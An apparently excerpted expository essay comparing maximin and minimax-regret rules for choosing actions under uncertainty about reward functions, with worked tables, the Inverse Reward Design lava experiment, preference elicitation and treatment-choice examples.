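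When the reference is the value of a baseline policy, the formula maximizes the smallest improvement over that policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) applies this to decisions about who should receive a treatment, when factors missing from the data influenced who received it in the past. The data then only narrow the treatment's average effect on a given kind of person to an interval. If the interval includes zero, the best rule under this formula keeps whatever the baseline does. Suppose the effect lies between −1 and 4. The rule treats these people only if the baseline does, even though the evidence is the same either way. Minimax regret would treat them, because treating risks a regret of 1 and not treating risks a regret of 4.

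Regret is the last row with its signs reversed, so a score of −6 against the best achievable value is a regret of 6. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two yield the same choice only in special cases. Wald's typical problems, where the best achievable value is always zero, are one such case. The formula shows that the two rules also agree when the best achievable value is any other number that is the same for every reward function, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the choice.

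A reference can also be an average. Barla and colleagues train several language models on separate parts of a set of comparisons and infer a reward function from each model. For each prompt, they subtract from each reward its average over responses in the data that model did not train on, then take the lowest result across the models. They justify the subtraction by assuming that the true reward averages zero over the data. This assumption loses no generality when there is only one reward function.

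When the rule takes a minimum over centred rewards, its choice can depend on the mix of responses in the data. Suppose that R1 and R2 are the rewards inferred from two models, and that the data contain only A and B. If more than 7/13 of the responses are A, the reference values are more than 6 points apart and the rule selects A. If fewer than 7/13 are A, it selects B, and at exactly 7/13 the two tie. The effect should fade with more data, because models that agree on all the differences between responses become identical after centring. With little data, a worst-case rule of this kind tends to favour what the data already contain.

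### The lava experiment

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt to build a robot on worst-case choice over reward functions, encountered the zero-point problem. It treats the reward function a designer writes as only evidence of what the designer wants. The designer tested that function in certain environments, so it is trustworthy only about things that occurred there. The robot assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. From this assumption, it infers a probability distribution over true reward functions.

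The test world, Lavaland, is a grid with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The designer wants the robot to reach the target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer would also want it to avoid lava, but forgets that lava might exist. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map is 5% lava. Because the training map has no lava, a reward function that punishes lava and one that rewards it would produce the same behaviour there, so the robot considers them equally likely. It samples reward functions from its distribution and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

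A robot that followed the designer's reward function literally tended to drive through the lava. The cautious robot mostly avoided it. It also did better at a second task, in which two sensors that had always matched in training gave different readings, and one of them gave the same reading for lava as for the target. In both tasks, the robot received a separate signal for each terrain. In a harder version, it received only 50 raw numbers for each cell, and the designer's reward came from a regression on 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains. The cautious robot still avoided lava. When the designer's reward instead relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

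In an appendix on how the robot plans, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features that describe the training environment doesn't change the robot's inference. Such a shift doesn't affect planning for the average reward either, but that method ignores the uncertainty the robot has inferred. Planning for the worst case does depend on the shift. In their example, a robot chooses between two actions, and a shift sets all the features of the second to zero. The robot then takes the second action unless the first is better under every sampled reward function. They call this clearly undesirable because the zeros are usually arbitrary, and conclude that "Rewards need a reference point."

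*Inverse Reward Design* compares three reference points, including the initial state and the average features of the behaviour that the designer's reward function produced in training. Setting the initial state to zero under every reward function makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure, which corresponds to using N. Using the average training features instead makes the robot fall back on something like its trained behaviour. This is close to a baseline policy, though the new map may not allow the robot to repeat that behaviour exactly.

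The remaining reference point was the logarithm of a sum over all possible paths:

$$c(R)=\log\int_{\xi}e^{R(\xi)}\,d\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is a path and $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. High-reward paths contribute most to the integral, so the result is a softened version of the best achievable value. For the three actions in the table, with a sum in place of the integral, the result is 10.003 for R1 and 5.008 for R2, compared with true maxima of 10 and 5. The worst-case choice is B, as it is under regret.

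The average training features worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it had learned. They expected the right reference to depend on the situation. They ran the comparison to find the best planning method before the main experiment. The success in Lavaland is therefore evidence only for worst-case planning with a reference suited to maps of that kind.

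The robot could find the worst reward function for a whole path or separately at each step, and this choice made an even bigger difference. Suppose a path has two steps, worth 3 and −1 under one reward function and −1 and 3 under another. The whole path is worth 2 under both, so its worst case is 2. Taken step by step, the worst case is −1 twice, or −2, so the robot would stay put for 0. The step-by-step method is more pessimistic because it allows the reward function to change between steps, which worried Regan and Boutilier.

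The step-by-step method was also substantially more robust. The suggested explanation is that the robot had only a limited sample of reward functions. The whole-path method works only if a single sampled function gives a low reward to every kind of terrain, while the step-by-step method can use a different function for each kind. If that is right, the extra pessimism was partly making up for poor sampling, and the method's advantage might shrink with better inference.

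Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids lava in this way also avoids good things it has never seen, "like a giant pot of gold". Lava and gold are both new, so the sampled reward functions include some that penalize each of them, which makes the worst case bad for both. Changing the reference from the initial state to the training average doesn't help, since neither contains any gold. They suggest that the robot should ask its designer when it meets something new.

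### Should a constant matter?

Milnor's *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND research memorandum whose title he reused for a 1954 chapter, compares rules for choosing under uncertainty by the conditions they satisfy. One condition, column linearity, requires that adding a constant to every entry in a column leave the ranking of the actions unchanged. Milnor's columns are states of the world, whereas the columns here are hypotheses. TU Delft's 2010 lecture slides, also titled *Games Against Nature*, call the same condition "bonus invariance", meaning that a bonus or penalty you receive whatever you do should not change your choice.

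Luce and Raiffa (1957) report Milnor's results in *Games and Decisions*. Three of his conditions distinguish maximin, minimax regret and a simple average that gives every column equal weight, because each rule fails a different one.

| Rule | A constant added to one column | An extra option | A column listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | No effect | No effect | Can change the order |
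| Maximin | Can change the order | No effect | No effect |
| Minimax regret | No effect | Can change the order | No effect |

The original table can illustrate how each rule fails. Maximin, averaging and minimax regret all choose B at first. Subtracting 20 from R1 makes maximin choose A. Listing R1 twice makes averaging choose A, which now averages 6 against about 4.3 for B. Adding an option worth 12 under R1 and −20 under R2 makes minimax regret choose A. Nobody would choose the new option, but it raises the best achievable value under R1 from 10 to 12, so B's largest regret becomes 8 while A's stays at 7.

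Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can be immune to both extra options and repeated columns while meeting three further conditions. The rule's ranking must be transitive, it must not favour one state over another when neither is more likely, and it must rank one option above another if the first is never worse and sometimes better. Maximin can be immune to both only because it fails the last condition, as it did when it tied N and B under D.

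Luce and Raiffa give an argument for the column condition that they credit to Rubin. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the system faces the original table or a second one, in which every action is worth −40 under R1 and 0 under R2. The choice makes no difference in the second table, so the system should choose as if it faced the first. The average values of N, A and B across the two tables are −20, −15 and −18 under R1, and 0, −1 and 2.5 under R2. Maximin gives A for this mixture, but B for the first table alone.

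They consider the objection to the condition that a cautious person may reasonably pay more attention to the state in which things are going worse, and that adding a large penalty to a column can make that column the worse state. They answer that this reasoning leads to unreasonable choices. Someone choosing between (500, −0.01) and (100, 0) would have to give up 400 in one state to avoid losing a hundredth of a point in the other. They find the condition perfectly reasonable, though they allow that it is a matter of taste.

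The case against adjusting the zero point is even weaker for reward functions learned from comparisons. When everyone in one state loses 40 dollars, they are poorer, and it makes sense to ask whether a cautious person should mind. But nobody is worse off when a training run happens to produce a reward function that is 40 points lower everywhere, so a maximin choice would depend on a number that corresponds to nothing.

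But reward levels are sometimes comparable across hypotheses. The hypotheses may all count the same thing, such as money or deaths, and disagree only about what else matters. Or the designer may know that one outcome is equally bad under every hypothesis. Suppose R1 assigns −15 to a warehouse fire that none of the three actions would cause, and R2 assigns it −40. If the designer is sure that the fire is equally bad under both, its value is the right reference. Measured from there, N, A and B are worth 15, 25 and 19 under R1, and 40, 38 and 45 under R2. Every action is worth less under R1, so maximin selects A, the best action under R1. A defender of maximin can fairly say that this is the pessimism the designer asked for, and that choosing by regret would discard the information about the fire.

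I think this answers the complaint that the levels are arbitrary, at least where such an outcome exists. Rubin's argument applies even when the penalty is real, so this doesn't answer it.

If the candidate reward functions agree on the value of only one outcome, that also fixes only their additive constants. To compare 15 points under R1 with 40 under R2, the designer must know that a point is worth the same under both, which requires a second outcome whose value the reward functions agree on. Regret needs the same information, because subtracting the best achievable value removes a reward function's constant but not its scale.

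## When regret separates the options and when it does not

Minimax regret measures how far each action falls short of the best achievable value under each hypothesis, and only then compares hypotheses. This cancels any constant added to a reward function, and it cancels a disaster shared by every action in the same way. If every action is worth −100 under some hypothesis, the best action is also worth −100, so every action has a regret of 0 under that hypothesis and the choice depends on the others.

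The table below gives regrets under the two bleak hypotheses used earlier. Under D, every action is worth −100. Under H, N is worth −99 and every other action is worth −100.

| Action | R1 | R2 | D | H | Largest regret with D added | Largest regret with H added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Minimax regret still chooses B when either D or H is added to the set, and B's largest regret remains 6. Maximin ties all three actions when D is added and chooses N when H is added.

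### Why a bleak hypothesis loses its grip

An action's regret under a hypothesis can't exceed that hypothesis's spread, meaning the gap between the values of its best and worst actions. Let $m^*$ be the smallest of the actions' largest regrets, which is 6 here. Every action already has a largest regret of at least $m^*$, so adding a hypothesis whose spread is $m^*$ or less can't raise any action's largest regret or change the choice. This holds even if the new hypothesis puts every value near −1,000,000.

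A bleak hypothesis regains influence as the differences between options under it grow. Suppose A and B are equal under H, and N is better than both by $d$ points. B still wins while $d$ is below 7. From 7 up to 10, A and B tie because both have a largest regret of $d$, so their differences under R1 and R2 no longer affect the choice between them. Above 10, N wins. Under maximin, N won at $d=1$ and would have won at $d=0.001$.

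Small errors in estimated values therefore do little damage. When the system estimated the values under D as −100.00, −99.99 and −100.02, maximin chose A by a margin of 0.01. The regrets under D are 0.01, 0 and 0.03, too small to affect the choice. Choosing by regret also rules out the action worth −50 under R1 and R2, which maximin took for its one-in-a-million chance of rescue under D. That action has a regret of 60 under R1. Maximin also ranked C, which was terrible under both original hypotheses, equal to everything else once D was in the set. Choosing by regret still rules out C, because its largest regret is 95.

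Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this insensitivity to tiny differences in one bleak scenario as a main reason why planners of power networks and flood defences like regret. They also compared the two rules on random problems with two scenarios and three possible decisions, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost over the two scenarios was 0.3429 for the decisions maximin favoured and 0.3286 for those regret favoured. Always taking the decision with the lowest average would give 0.325, so regret closes about four fifths of the gap. This is only mild support for regret, because the test favours rules that behave like averaging and few of the random problems would contain a shared disaster.

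There is also a more basic reason to ignore D. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes maximum regret as a measure of how much worse a decision may be because the chooser doesn't know the true state. Learning that D is true would be bad news, but it wouldn't help the system choose, so not knowing it doesn't make the decision worse.

### The opponent's reward and the opponent's policy

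In the setting where a system must choose a whole policy, Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three stages. Let $f$ record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy under a reward function $r$ is then $r\cdot f$, the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. Minimax regret is

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\max_{g}\;\bigl(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\bigr)$$

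The innermost stage finds the best rival policy $g$ for a given reward function. The other two stages find each policy's largest regret and pick the policy for which it is smallest, as they did for single actions.

Minimizing worst-case regret is a game in which the system commits to a policy and an opponent answers with a reward function and a rival policy that outscores the system's policy by as much as possible under that function. Under maximin, the opponent needs only a reward function that gives the system's policy a low score, whereas under regret it also needs a rival policy that scores higher. The regret opponent therefore gains nothing by choosing D, because no rival does better under D.

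An admitted set usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so a program can't check them all. Regan and Boutilier keep a short list of the opponent's replies and add to it. On the table with R1 and R2, ignoring mixtures, the procedure would run like this:

1. The list is empty, so every action looks equally good. Suppose the program proposes N. The opponent's best reply is R1 with A as the rival, a gap of 10, and this goes on the list.
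2. Judged only against that reply, A has no regret, so the program proposes A. The opponent answers with R2 and B, a gap of 7.
3. Judged against both replies, B does best, with a regret of 6. The opponent's best answer is R1 with A, also a gap of 6, which is already on the list. The program stops.

The slow part of computing minimax regret is finding the opponent's best reply. The exact method does this by solving an optimization with a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, which limits it to small problems. A relaxed version is much faster, and its average error in minimax regret was well under 10% on random problems.

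Regan and Boutilier use the same game to decide what to ask the user. Each question has the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", and either answer halves the interval in which that reward can lie. The program weights the width of each interval by how often the system's policy or the rival policy collects that reward, then asks about the reward with the largest weighted width. It doesn't ask about rewards that neither policy collects, because the answers can't reduce the regret.

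The first test used 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions each, so each had 50 unknown rewards. The regret-based procedure found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. A simpler strategy that always halved the widest interval cut the total to 15.6% but took longer to reduce regret. In a larger test, a program divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 rewards to specify. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the rewards. A maximin version of the procedure asked questions about 68% of them.

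The regret-based procedure's questions were more useful, and except in the very early stages it beat the maximin procedures even on guaranteed value, the measure they optimize. This is good evidence that regret identifies the uncertainty that affects the choice, although the tests used random rewards with separate bounds and didn't include anything like D or H.

The opponent in this game must keep one reward function for the whole run. Suppose a system goes left or right twice. Under one hypothesis, each move left gives a reward of 1 and each move right gives 0, and the other hypothesis reverses this. Going once each way earns 1 under either hypothesis, and the best possible total is 2, so the largest regret is 1. Going the same way twice has a largest regret of 2. But if the opponent may switch hypotheses between steps, it can make every choice wrong, and all four plans tie with a largest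 regret of 2.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows that a step-by-step method is exact when the uncertainties at different state-action pairs are independent, but overstates the regret when they are linked. As a compromise, the paper lets the opponent change its choice only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ gives a better answer but takes more computation. A designer who skips this compromise to save time may bring back ties that the reward hypotheses themselves don't produce.

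### Avoidable disasters

Regret ignores only the part of the harm that no available action would avoid. We now add two hypotheses with avoidable disasters. Under $X_A$, action A is worth −100 and the others are worth 0. Under $X_B$, the same is true of B. The last column also adds $X_N$, under which the same is true of N.

| Action | Largest regret under R1 and R2 | Regret under $X_A$ | Regret under $X_B$ | Regret under $X_N$ | Largest without $X_N$ | Largest with $X_N$ |
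|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| A | 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With $X_A$ and $X_B$ in the set, minimizing worst-case regret leads to N, as maximin does. Even if randomizing is allowed, the best mixture takes N about 82% of the time, because a larger share for A or B would risk too much under the hypothesis that makes that option a disaster.

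With $X_N$ in the set as well, all three actions tie at a regret of 100. Every hypothesis has at least two actions that avoid disaster, but the system can't tell which disaster to avoid. If it can randomize, the best mixture takes each action a third of the time, which gives a maximum expected regret of about 33. R1 and R2 don't affect that mixture, so the system chooses at random and ignores everything it knows about ordinary success.

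If every action is disastrous under some hypothesis, regret can still separate the options when the actions all share the same disaster. When each action has its own disaster, and these are about equally bad, regret fails in the same way as maximin.

In less extreme cases, it is much harder to make minimax regret choose inaction, because regret weighs an action's loss against the reward forgone by choosing N. In the earlier case, maximin rejected B because it was worth −0.01 under a hypothesis where A was worth 3. B's regret under that hypothesis is 3.01, but its largest regret is still 6, so minimax regret chooses B. If $X_A$ and $X_B$ each lost only 9 points, minimax regret would no longer choose N, because choosing N means forgoing 10 points under R1.

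Minimizing the largest regret also gives a different result from maximin when the candidates are R1 and −R1. Under −R1, N, A and B are worth 0, −10 and −4, so their regrets are 0, 10 and 4. Their largest regrets across the two functions are 10, 10 and 6, so B is still chosen, although no action can beat N under maximin. When the set contains only a function $v$ and its negative, an action's largest regret is its distance from the farther end of $v$'s range, so the action closest to the middle is chosen. Under R1 the range runs from 0 to 10, and B, at 4, is closest to 5. A system that can't tell whether its user wants something or hates it will therefore aim for a moderate amount. If the actions were worth 10, 0 and −10, with inaction worth 0, it would do nothing.

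Because minimax regret weighs losses against gains, it avoids the paralysis of maximin but also loses part of the protection against Goodhart's law. At even odds, a system that averages takes the earlier action worth 1,000 under R1 and −500 under R2. When that action is available, N, A and B have regrets of 1,000, 990 and 996 under R1, while the action's own largest regret is 505. Minimax regret therefore selects it, while maximin would reject it.

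Minimax regret is also a worst-case rule, so a few hypotheses can determine its result. Anderson and Zachary prove that when the choice is a point in a continuous space of $n$ dimensions, and certain convexity and uniqueness conditions hold, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer. This is true for both worst-case cost and worst-case regret. If the decision is a single number, such as how much generating capacity to build, all but two scenarios could be removed without changing the answer. Anderson and Zachary warn that the planner may have replaced arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

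### The scale of each hypothesis

Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which policies are best under it, but it can change which policy minimax regret selects. If R1 is multiplied by ten, N, A and B are worth 0, 100 and 40 under R1, and B's regret rises from 6 to 60. A's largest regret is still 7, from R2, so minimax regret now selects A instead of B. Any multiplier above 7/6 causes this switch. Multiplying both reward functions by the same positive number doesn't change the choice. Maximin still selects B in this example because only B is positive under both hypotheses, but in general its choice also depends on scale.

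We cannot infer the scale of a reward function from optimal behaviour, however long we observe it, because someone who acts optimally for R1 would act the same way for 10 × R1.

Comparisons between responses give some information about the size of reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that people pick the better response 62% of the time, and a gap of 5 means that they pick it more than 99% of the time. But the gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. If everyone agrees on which of two fonts is easier to read but people disagree about which of two medical treatments is better, the gap between the fonts will be larger, even though less depends on that choice.

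Rescaling every hypothesis so that its best and worst actions are one point apart can stop regret from separating the options. In the original table, B still wins after rescaling, with a largest regret of 0.6. When H is included, however, rescaling makes its one-point difference count as much as the whole range of R1. A and B then have a regret of 1 under H, N has a regret of 1 under R1, and all three tie. Before rescaling, H did not affect the choice only because its differences were small, and rescaling discards that information.

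If the designer instead admits every positive multiple of R1 and R2, every action's worst-case regret becomes infinite. For a multiplier $k$, N has regret $10k$ under $k$ × R1, A has regret $7k$ under $k$ × R2, and B has regret $6k$ under $k$ × R1. These regrets grow without limit as $k$ does, so the actions tie. Randomizing doesn't help, because worst-case regret is finite only for a choice that is best under both R1 and R2, and no mixture is.

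The same thing can happen with rewards inferred from demonstrations. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that a system should perform as well as possible under the worst reward function that fits the data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by the same two researchers and the source of the earlier result about unlimited rewards, describes this approach as minimizing the largest regret.

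In their proof that every policy can tie, an expert at a starting state always takes the first of three actions, and the system must then act in a new environment. Consider the policy that copies the expert. One reward function pays nothing at the starting state and $k$ per step everywhere else. It fits the demonstration because it makes every policy optimal in the expert's environment. In the new environment, the first action keeps the system at the starting state, while another action leads out. The copying policy therefore falls short by

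$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,k$$

At γ = 0.9 that is $9k$, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large. For the remaining policies, the proof uses similar reward functions, such as one that gives reward $k$ for the first action at the starting state and 0 for the other two. Every policy, including every random mixture, has an infinite worst-case shortfall, so they all solve the problem equally well.

Worst-case methods avoid this by admitting only reward functions whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. No policy can then fall short by more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 at γ = 0.9, and regret can separate policies again. But the limit of 1 comes from the designer, not the expert. If the designer allows multiples of the table's R1 up to $k_1$ and of its R2 up to $k_2$, A's largest regret is $7k_2$ and B's is $6k_1$, so the choice between A and B depends only on the two limits.

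Lazzati and Metelli object that the bias this set introduces is unknown, and they show that a uniform prior over it is biased. Their example has two states and two actions, which gives four deterministic policies. As γ approaches 1, one of these policies is best for only a sixth of the set, rather than a quarter, because it is best only when three of the four rewards fall in one particular order out of six. Their replacement set limits the value of the best policy and how far other actions fall short of it, instead of the rewards themselves. Each deterministic policy is then best for an equal share of the set in the expert's environment, although this may not hold in a new one. They prefer averaging over this set to taking the worst case, so their work doesn't test how regret would behave with it.

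### Options that nobody takes

An option the system never chooses can change how regret ranks the others, as the option worth 12 under R1 did earlier. The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Manski quotes, considered this a very serious objection in 1954, because an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a case where three actions tie on regret, and removing one of them leaves a single winner among the rest.

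Anderson and Zachary show that for any option that is strictly best in one scenario, someone can design an extra option that makes the regret rule select it. They point out that a firm bidding for a contract could exploit this by submitting a bid that it has no hope of winning. In one of their examples, a planner chooses among three projects whose costs are independent. With all three available, the regret rule selects only the second, and with the third withdrawn it selects the first and second together. The third project is never selected, but it would save money in one scenario, and this raises the standard for judging the other options.

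The problem also weakens regret's answer to shared disasters. Suppose the system discovers an action Z that is worth 0 under D and H but −200 under R1 and R2. Z's largest regret is 210, so a system that can't randomize never takes it. But D is no longer a shared disaster, because Z avoids it. N, A and B now each have a regret of 100 under D, so they tie. If the set contains H instead, N has a regret of 99 and A and B have regrets of 100, so N wins. Adding an option that the system refuses therefore reproduces both of maximin's results. A more capable system will probably find more options like Z.

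Manski replies that violating this principle matters only if it makes the chooser worse off. A unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning no other option is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under some. Such an option would have no more regret under any hypothesis, so the original choice could not be unique. Manski also cites Amartya Sen's argument that consistency principles can't settle the merits of a rule without considering the context of the decision.

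Other defenders replace the principle with a weaker one, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under it, an added option may change the choice among the old ones only if it beats all of them in at least one state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a seller adds an inferior product to make another one look more attractive. A decoy that is worse than an existing option under every hypothesis can't change which option minimax regret selects.

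These replies are correct, since Z doesn't make the system choose a dominated action and is strictly best under D. But the weaker principle helps little when the admitted set is broad. If the set contains nearly every reward function that fits someone's behaviour, nearly every option is strictly best under one of them and can therefore change the ranking.

Combining regrets with a different formula won't by itself stop unchosen options from affecting the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies Chernoff's principle is equivalent to averaging with some fixed set of probabilities. The designer must either accept this dependence on unchosen options or return to the probabilities that worst-case choice was supposed to avoid.

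### Disasters that are slightly worse for some actions

Regret clearly gives the right result for D, where nothing the system does makes any difference. Its result for H is less clearly right, because N is better under H and choosing B gives up that advantage.

A designer can check how confident in H someone would have to be to object to choosing B over N. B scores 4 points more than N if R1 is correct, 5 more if R2 is correct, and 1 less if H is correct. Someone who averages over the candidates would therefore prefer N only if they gave H a probability above 80%, or above 83% if they put all the remaining probability on R2. Below 80%, every averager would prefer B, as minimizing regret does. An averager who prefers N would consider B a mistake, but would expect to lose at most one point by choosing it.

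The regret rule ignores how probable each hypothesis is. If the designer adds 999 more hypotheses with the same values as H, the largest regrets don't change and the rule still selects B. This looks like a fault when most of the outcomes the designer considers likely are bleak and the system can make each of them slightly better.

If a point matters more when things are already terrible, as a defender of maximin may also argue, the values should reflect that. Suppose a point means one life under every hypothesis, and −100 means that all hundred people in a building die. Then the better option saves one person under H, while B saves four more people than N under R1 and five more under R2. Saving one person under H does not matter more than saving four or five under the other hypotheses. But if −99 means that a few people survive to rebuild a society and −100 means that nobody does, a one-point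 gap probably understates the difference, and the designer should widen it.

Limits on the size of rewards make this kind of error easy to make. Suppose N is really worth −1,000 under some hypothesis and A and B are worth −5,000, but the designer cuts off every value at −100. The hypothesis then looks the same as D, so it no longer affects the regret comparison, and the system chooses B even though N would have avoided four fifths of the harm. With the original values, A and B would have regrets of 4,000 under that hypothesis, and the system would choose N.

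## Why a maximin chooser can ignore evidence

So far the system has chosen once, with no chance to learn which reward hypothesis is correct. Under maximin, the bleak hypothesis that determines its choice without evidence can also make evidence worthless to it, even if that evidence is free and very reliable.

### Savage's ladder

Savage complained in his 1951 article that the maximin rule is "ultra-pessimistic" and can leave a person "behaving as though he were in complete ignorance" after any amount of relevant experiment, as quoted in Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage gives the example of someone who can either use a ladder that may be defective or throw it away and buy a new one. The ladder's two possible conditions correspond to reward hypotheses.

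| Act | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new one | −1 | −1 |
| Use the old one | −10 | 1 |

A maximin chooser buys a new ladder, which doesn't seem unreasonable. Suppose that a free inspection gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the old ladder's condition. Someone who uses the old ladder if it passes and buys a new one if it fails can expect −1.9 if the old ladder is defective and 0.8 if it is sound. Since −1.9 is below the −1 from buying a new ladder, the maximin chooser still buys one, even after the old ladder has passed. An inspection that is right 99.9% of the time raises the worst case only to −1.009, which is still below −1.

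If the inspection never passed a defective ladder, following it would have a worst case of −1, and following it and ignoring it would be equally good under maximin. No evidence could raise that worst case, because nothing the person does with a defective ladder earns more than −1. Savage called the result "absurd on the face of it".

Minimax regret, unlike maximin, follows the inspection. Buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 points if the old one is sound, and using the old one has a regret of 9 if it is defective. Without an inspection, and leaving out random mixtures, the lowest worst-case regret is 2. Following the 90% accurate inspection lowers it to 0.9, because the expected regret is 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound.

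### A trial that cannot change the treatment

Manski's example is a choice between an established medical treatment and a new one. Suppose the established treatment succeeds half the time, and the new one has an unknown success rate β between 0 and 1. A trial gives the new treatment to N patients, and n of them do well. A treatment rule δ(n) is the fraction of future patients who will get the new treatment after that result. The expected success rate under the rule is

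$$W(\delta,\beta)=\tfrac12+\left(\beta-\tfrac12\right)\mathbb{E}_\beta[\delta(n)]$$

When β is strictly between 0 and 1, every trial result has some chance of occurring. So if the rule adopts the new treatment for even one possible result, the expectation on the right is above 0 for every such β, and at β = 0.4 the rule does worse than one half. Never adopting the new treatment gives one half at every β, so it is the only maximin rule. The planner keeps the old treatment even if the new one cures every patient in a trial of a thousand.

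This gives very little protection. A rule that adopts the new treatment only if all ten patients in a trial do well loses the most when the new treatment's success rate is β = 5/11, and even then it loses fewer than two successes per 100,000 future patients. If the new treatment always works, the rule doubles the success rate. Maximin still rejects the rule, and so behaves like a Bayesian who was certain from the start that the new treatment was worse.

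Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) generalize the result in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. Keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin choice if the status quo's lowest value over all states equals its lowest value over the states where it is at least as good as the new policy. Manski's example meets this condition because the old treatment is worth one half in every state. In their own example, a government considers a policy already tried in other countries. It has estimates from those countries and a limit on how fast the effect can change as countries become less alike, but if it uses maximin, it still never adopts the policy.

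They add that all decision rules are typically maximin if both options are unknown and can be arbitrarily bad, which is the shared-disaster tie again. If the old treatment's success rate could also be anything from 0 to 1, every rule would have a worst case of 0, even one that adopted the new treatment only after it had failed.

Maximin can ignore evidence partly because the formula averages over trial results, so any chance of a wrong adoption lowers the score. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) shows that maximin can use data if the planner looks at a low percentile of the rule's results across repeated trials instead of the average. For example, in a trial of ten patients, if the new treatment is worse, at least nine of them do well less than 1.1% of the time. A rule that adopts after nine or more successes therefore has a 5th-percentile result of at least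 one half at every β, but this only ties it with never adopting.

### The same trial under minimax regret

The rule's regret is the loss from giving some patients the worse treatment:

$$\text{Regret}(\delta,\beta)=\begin{cases}(\beta-\tfrac12)\,(1-\mathbb{E}_\beta[\delta(n)]) & \text{if }\beta\ge\tfrac12\\[4pt](\tfrac12-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[\delta(n)] & \text{if }\beta<\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

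Never adopting has a regret of 0.5 at β = 1. Without a trial, the planner's best option is to give each treatment to half the patients, which has a maximum regret of 0.25.

Suppose one patient tries the new treatment, and the planner adopts it if that patient does well, which happens with probability β. At β = 1/4, the planner adopts the treatment a quarter of the time and loses 1/4 when that happens, so the regret is 1/16. This is the largest regret for any β below 1/2. By symmetry, the largest regret for any β above 1/2 is also 1/16, at β = 3/4. The table gives the best rule for each of the smallest trials.

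| Trial patients | Minimax-regret rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the patients get each treatment | 0.25 |
| 1 | Adopt after a success | 0.0625 |
| 2 | Adopt after two successes, split patients equally after one | 0.0625 |
| 3 | Adopt after two or three successes | 0.0435 |

Manski reports that, for larger trials, the minimax-regret rule is close to an "empirical success" rule, which picks whichever treatment has the better record. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, applied the regret criterion to randomized experiments and used bounds on regret because the exact value is hard to calculate for such rules. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, calculated it exactly and confirmed that empirical success is a good approximation in many cases, but not for small samples or some trial designs. The planner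 needs more data when neither treatment's success rate is known. Schlag (2006), in *ELEVEN*, found that a minimax-regret rule needs 11 tests to limit the error to 5%.

### Evidence that regret ignores

The second patient in the table does not lower the largest regret, so a planner who follows minimax regret would pay nothing for that patient. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, used this kind of case against Savage. He gives an example where minimax regret is ultra-pessimistic and maximin isn't. He also proves that for any table with at least three states, some experiment makes the minimax rule ultra-pessimistic, whether the entries are incomes or regrets.

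This can happen with the avoidable disasters from the last section. When A, B and N each have a disaster of their own, even the best mixture has a largest regret of about 33. Perfect evidence on whether R1 or R2 is correct can't lower that regret if it doesn't help identify which action is the disaster.

Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, replies that minimax regret is more resilient than this suggests. In some problems no experiment has any value under maximin, but one can always devise an experiment that a minimax-regret chooser would pay for. In the example above, evidence that identified the disastrous action would be worth a great deal. Sadler also points out that Bayesians decline to pay for some relevant experiments. The second trial patient is an example, since a Bayesian who thinks every value of β equally likely expects a success rate of about 0.583 after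 one trial patient and exactly the same after two.

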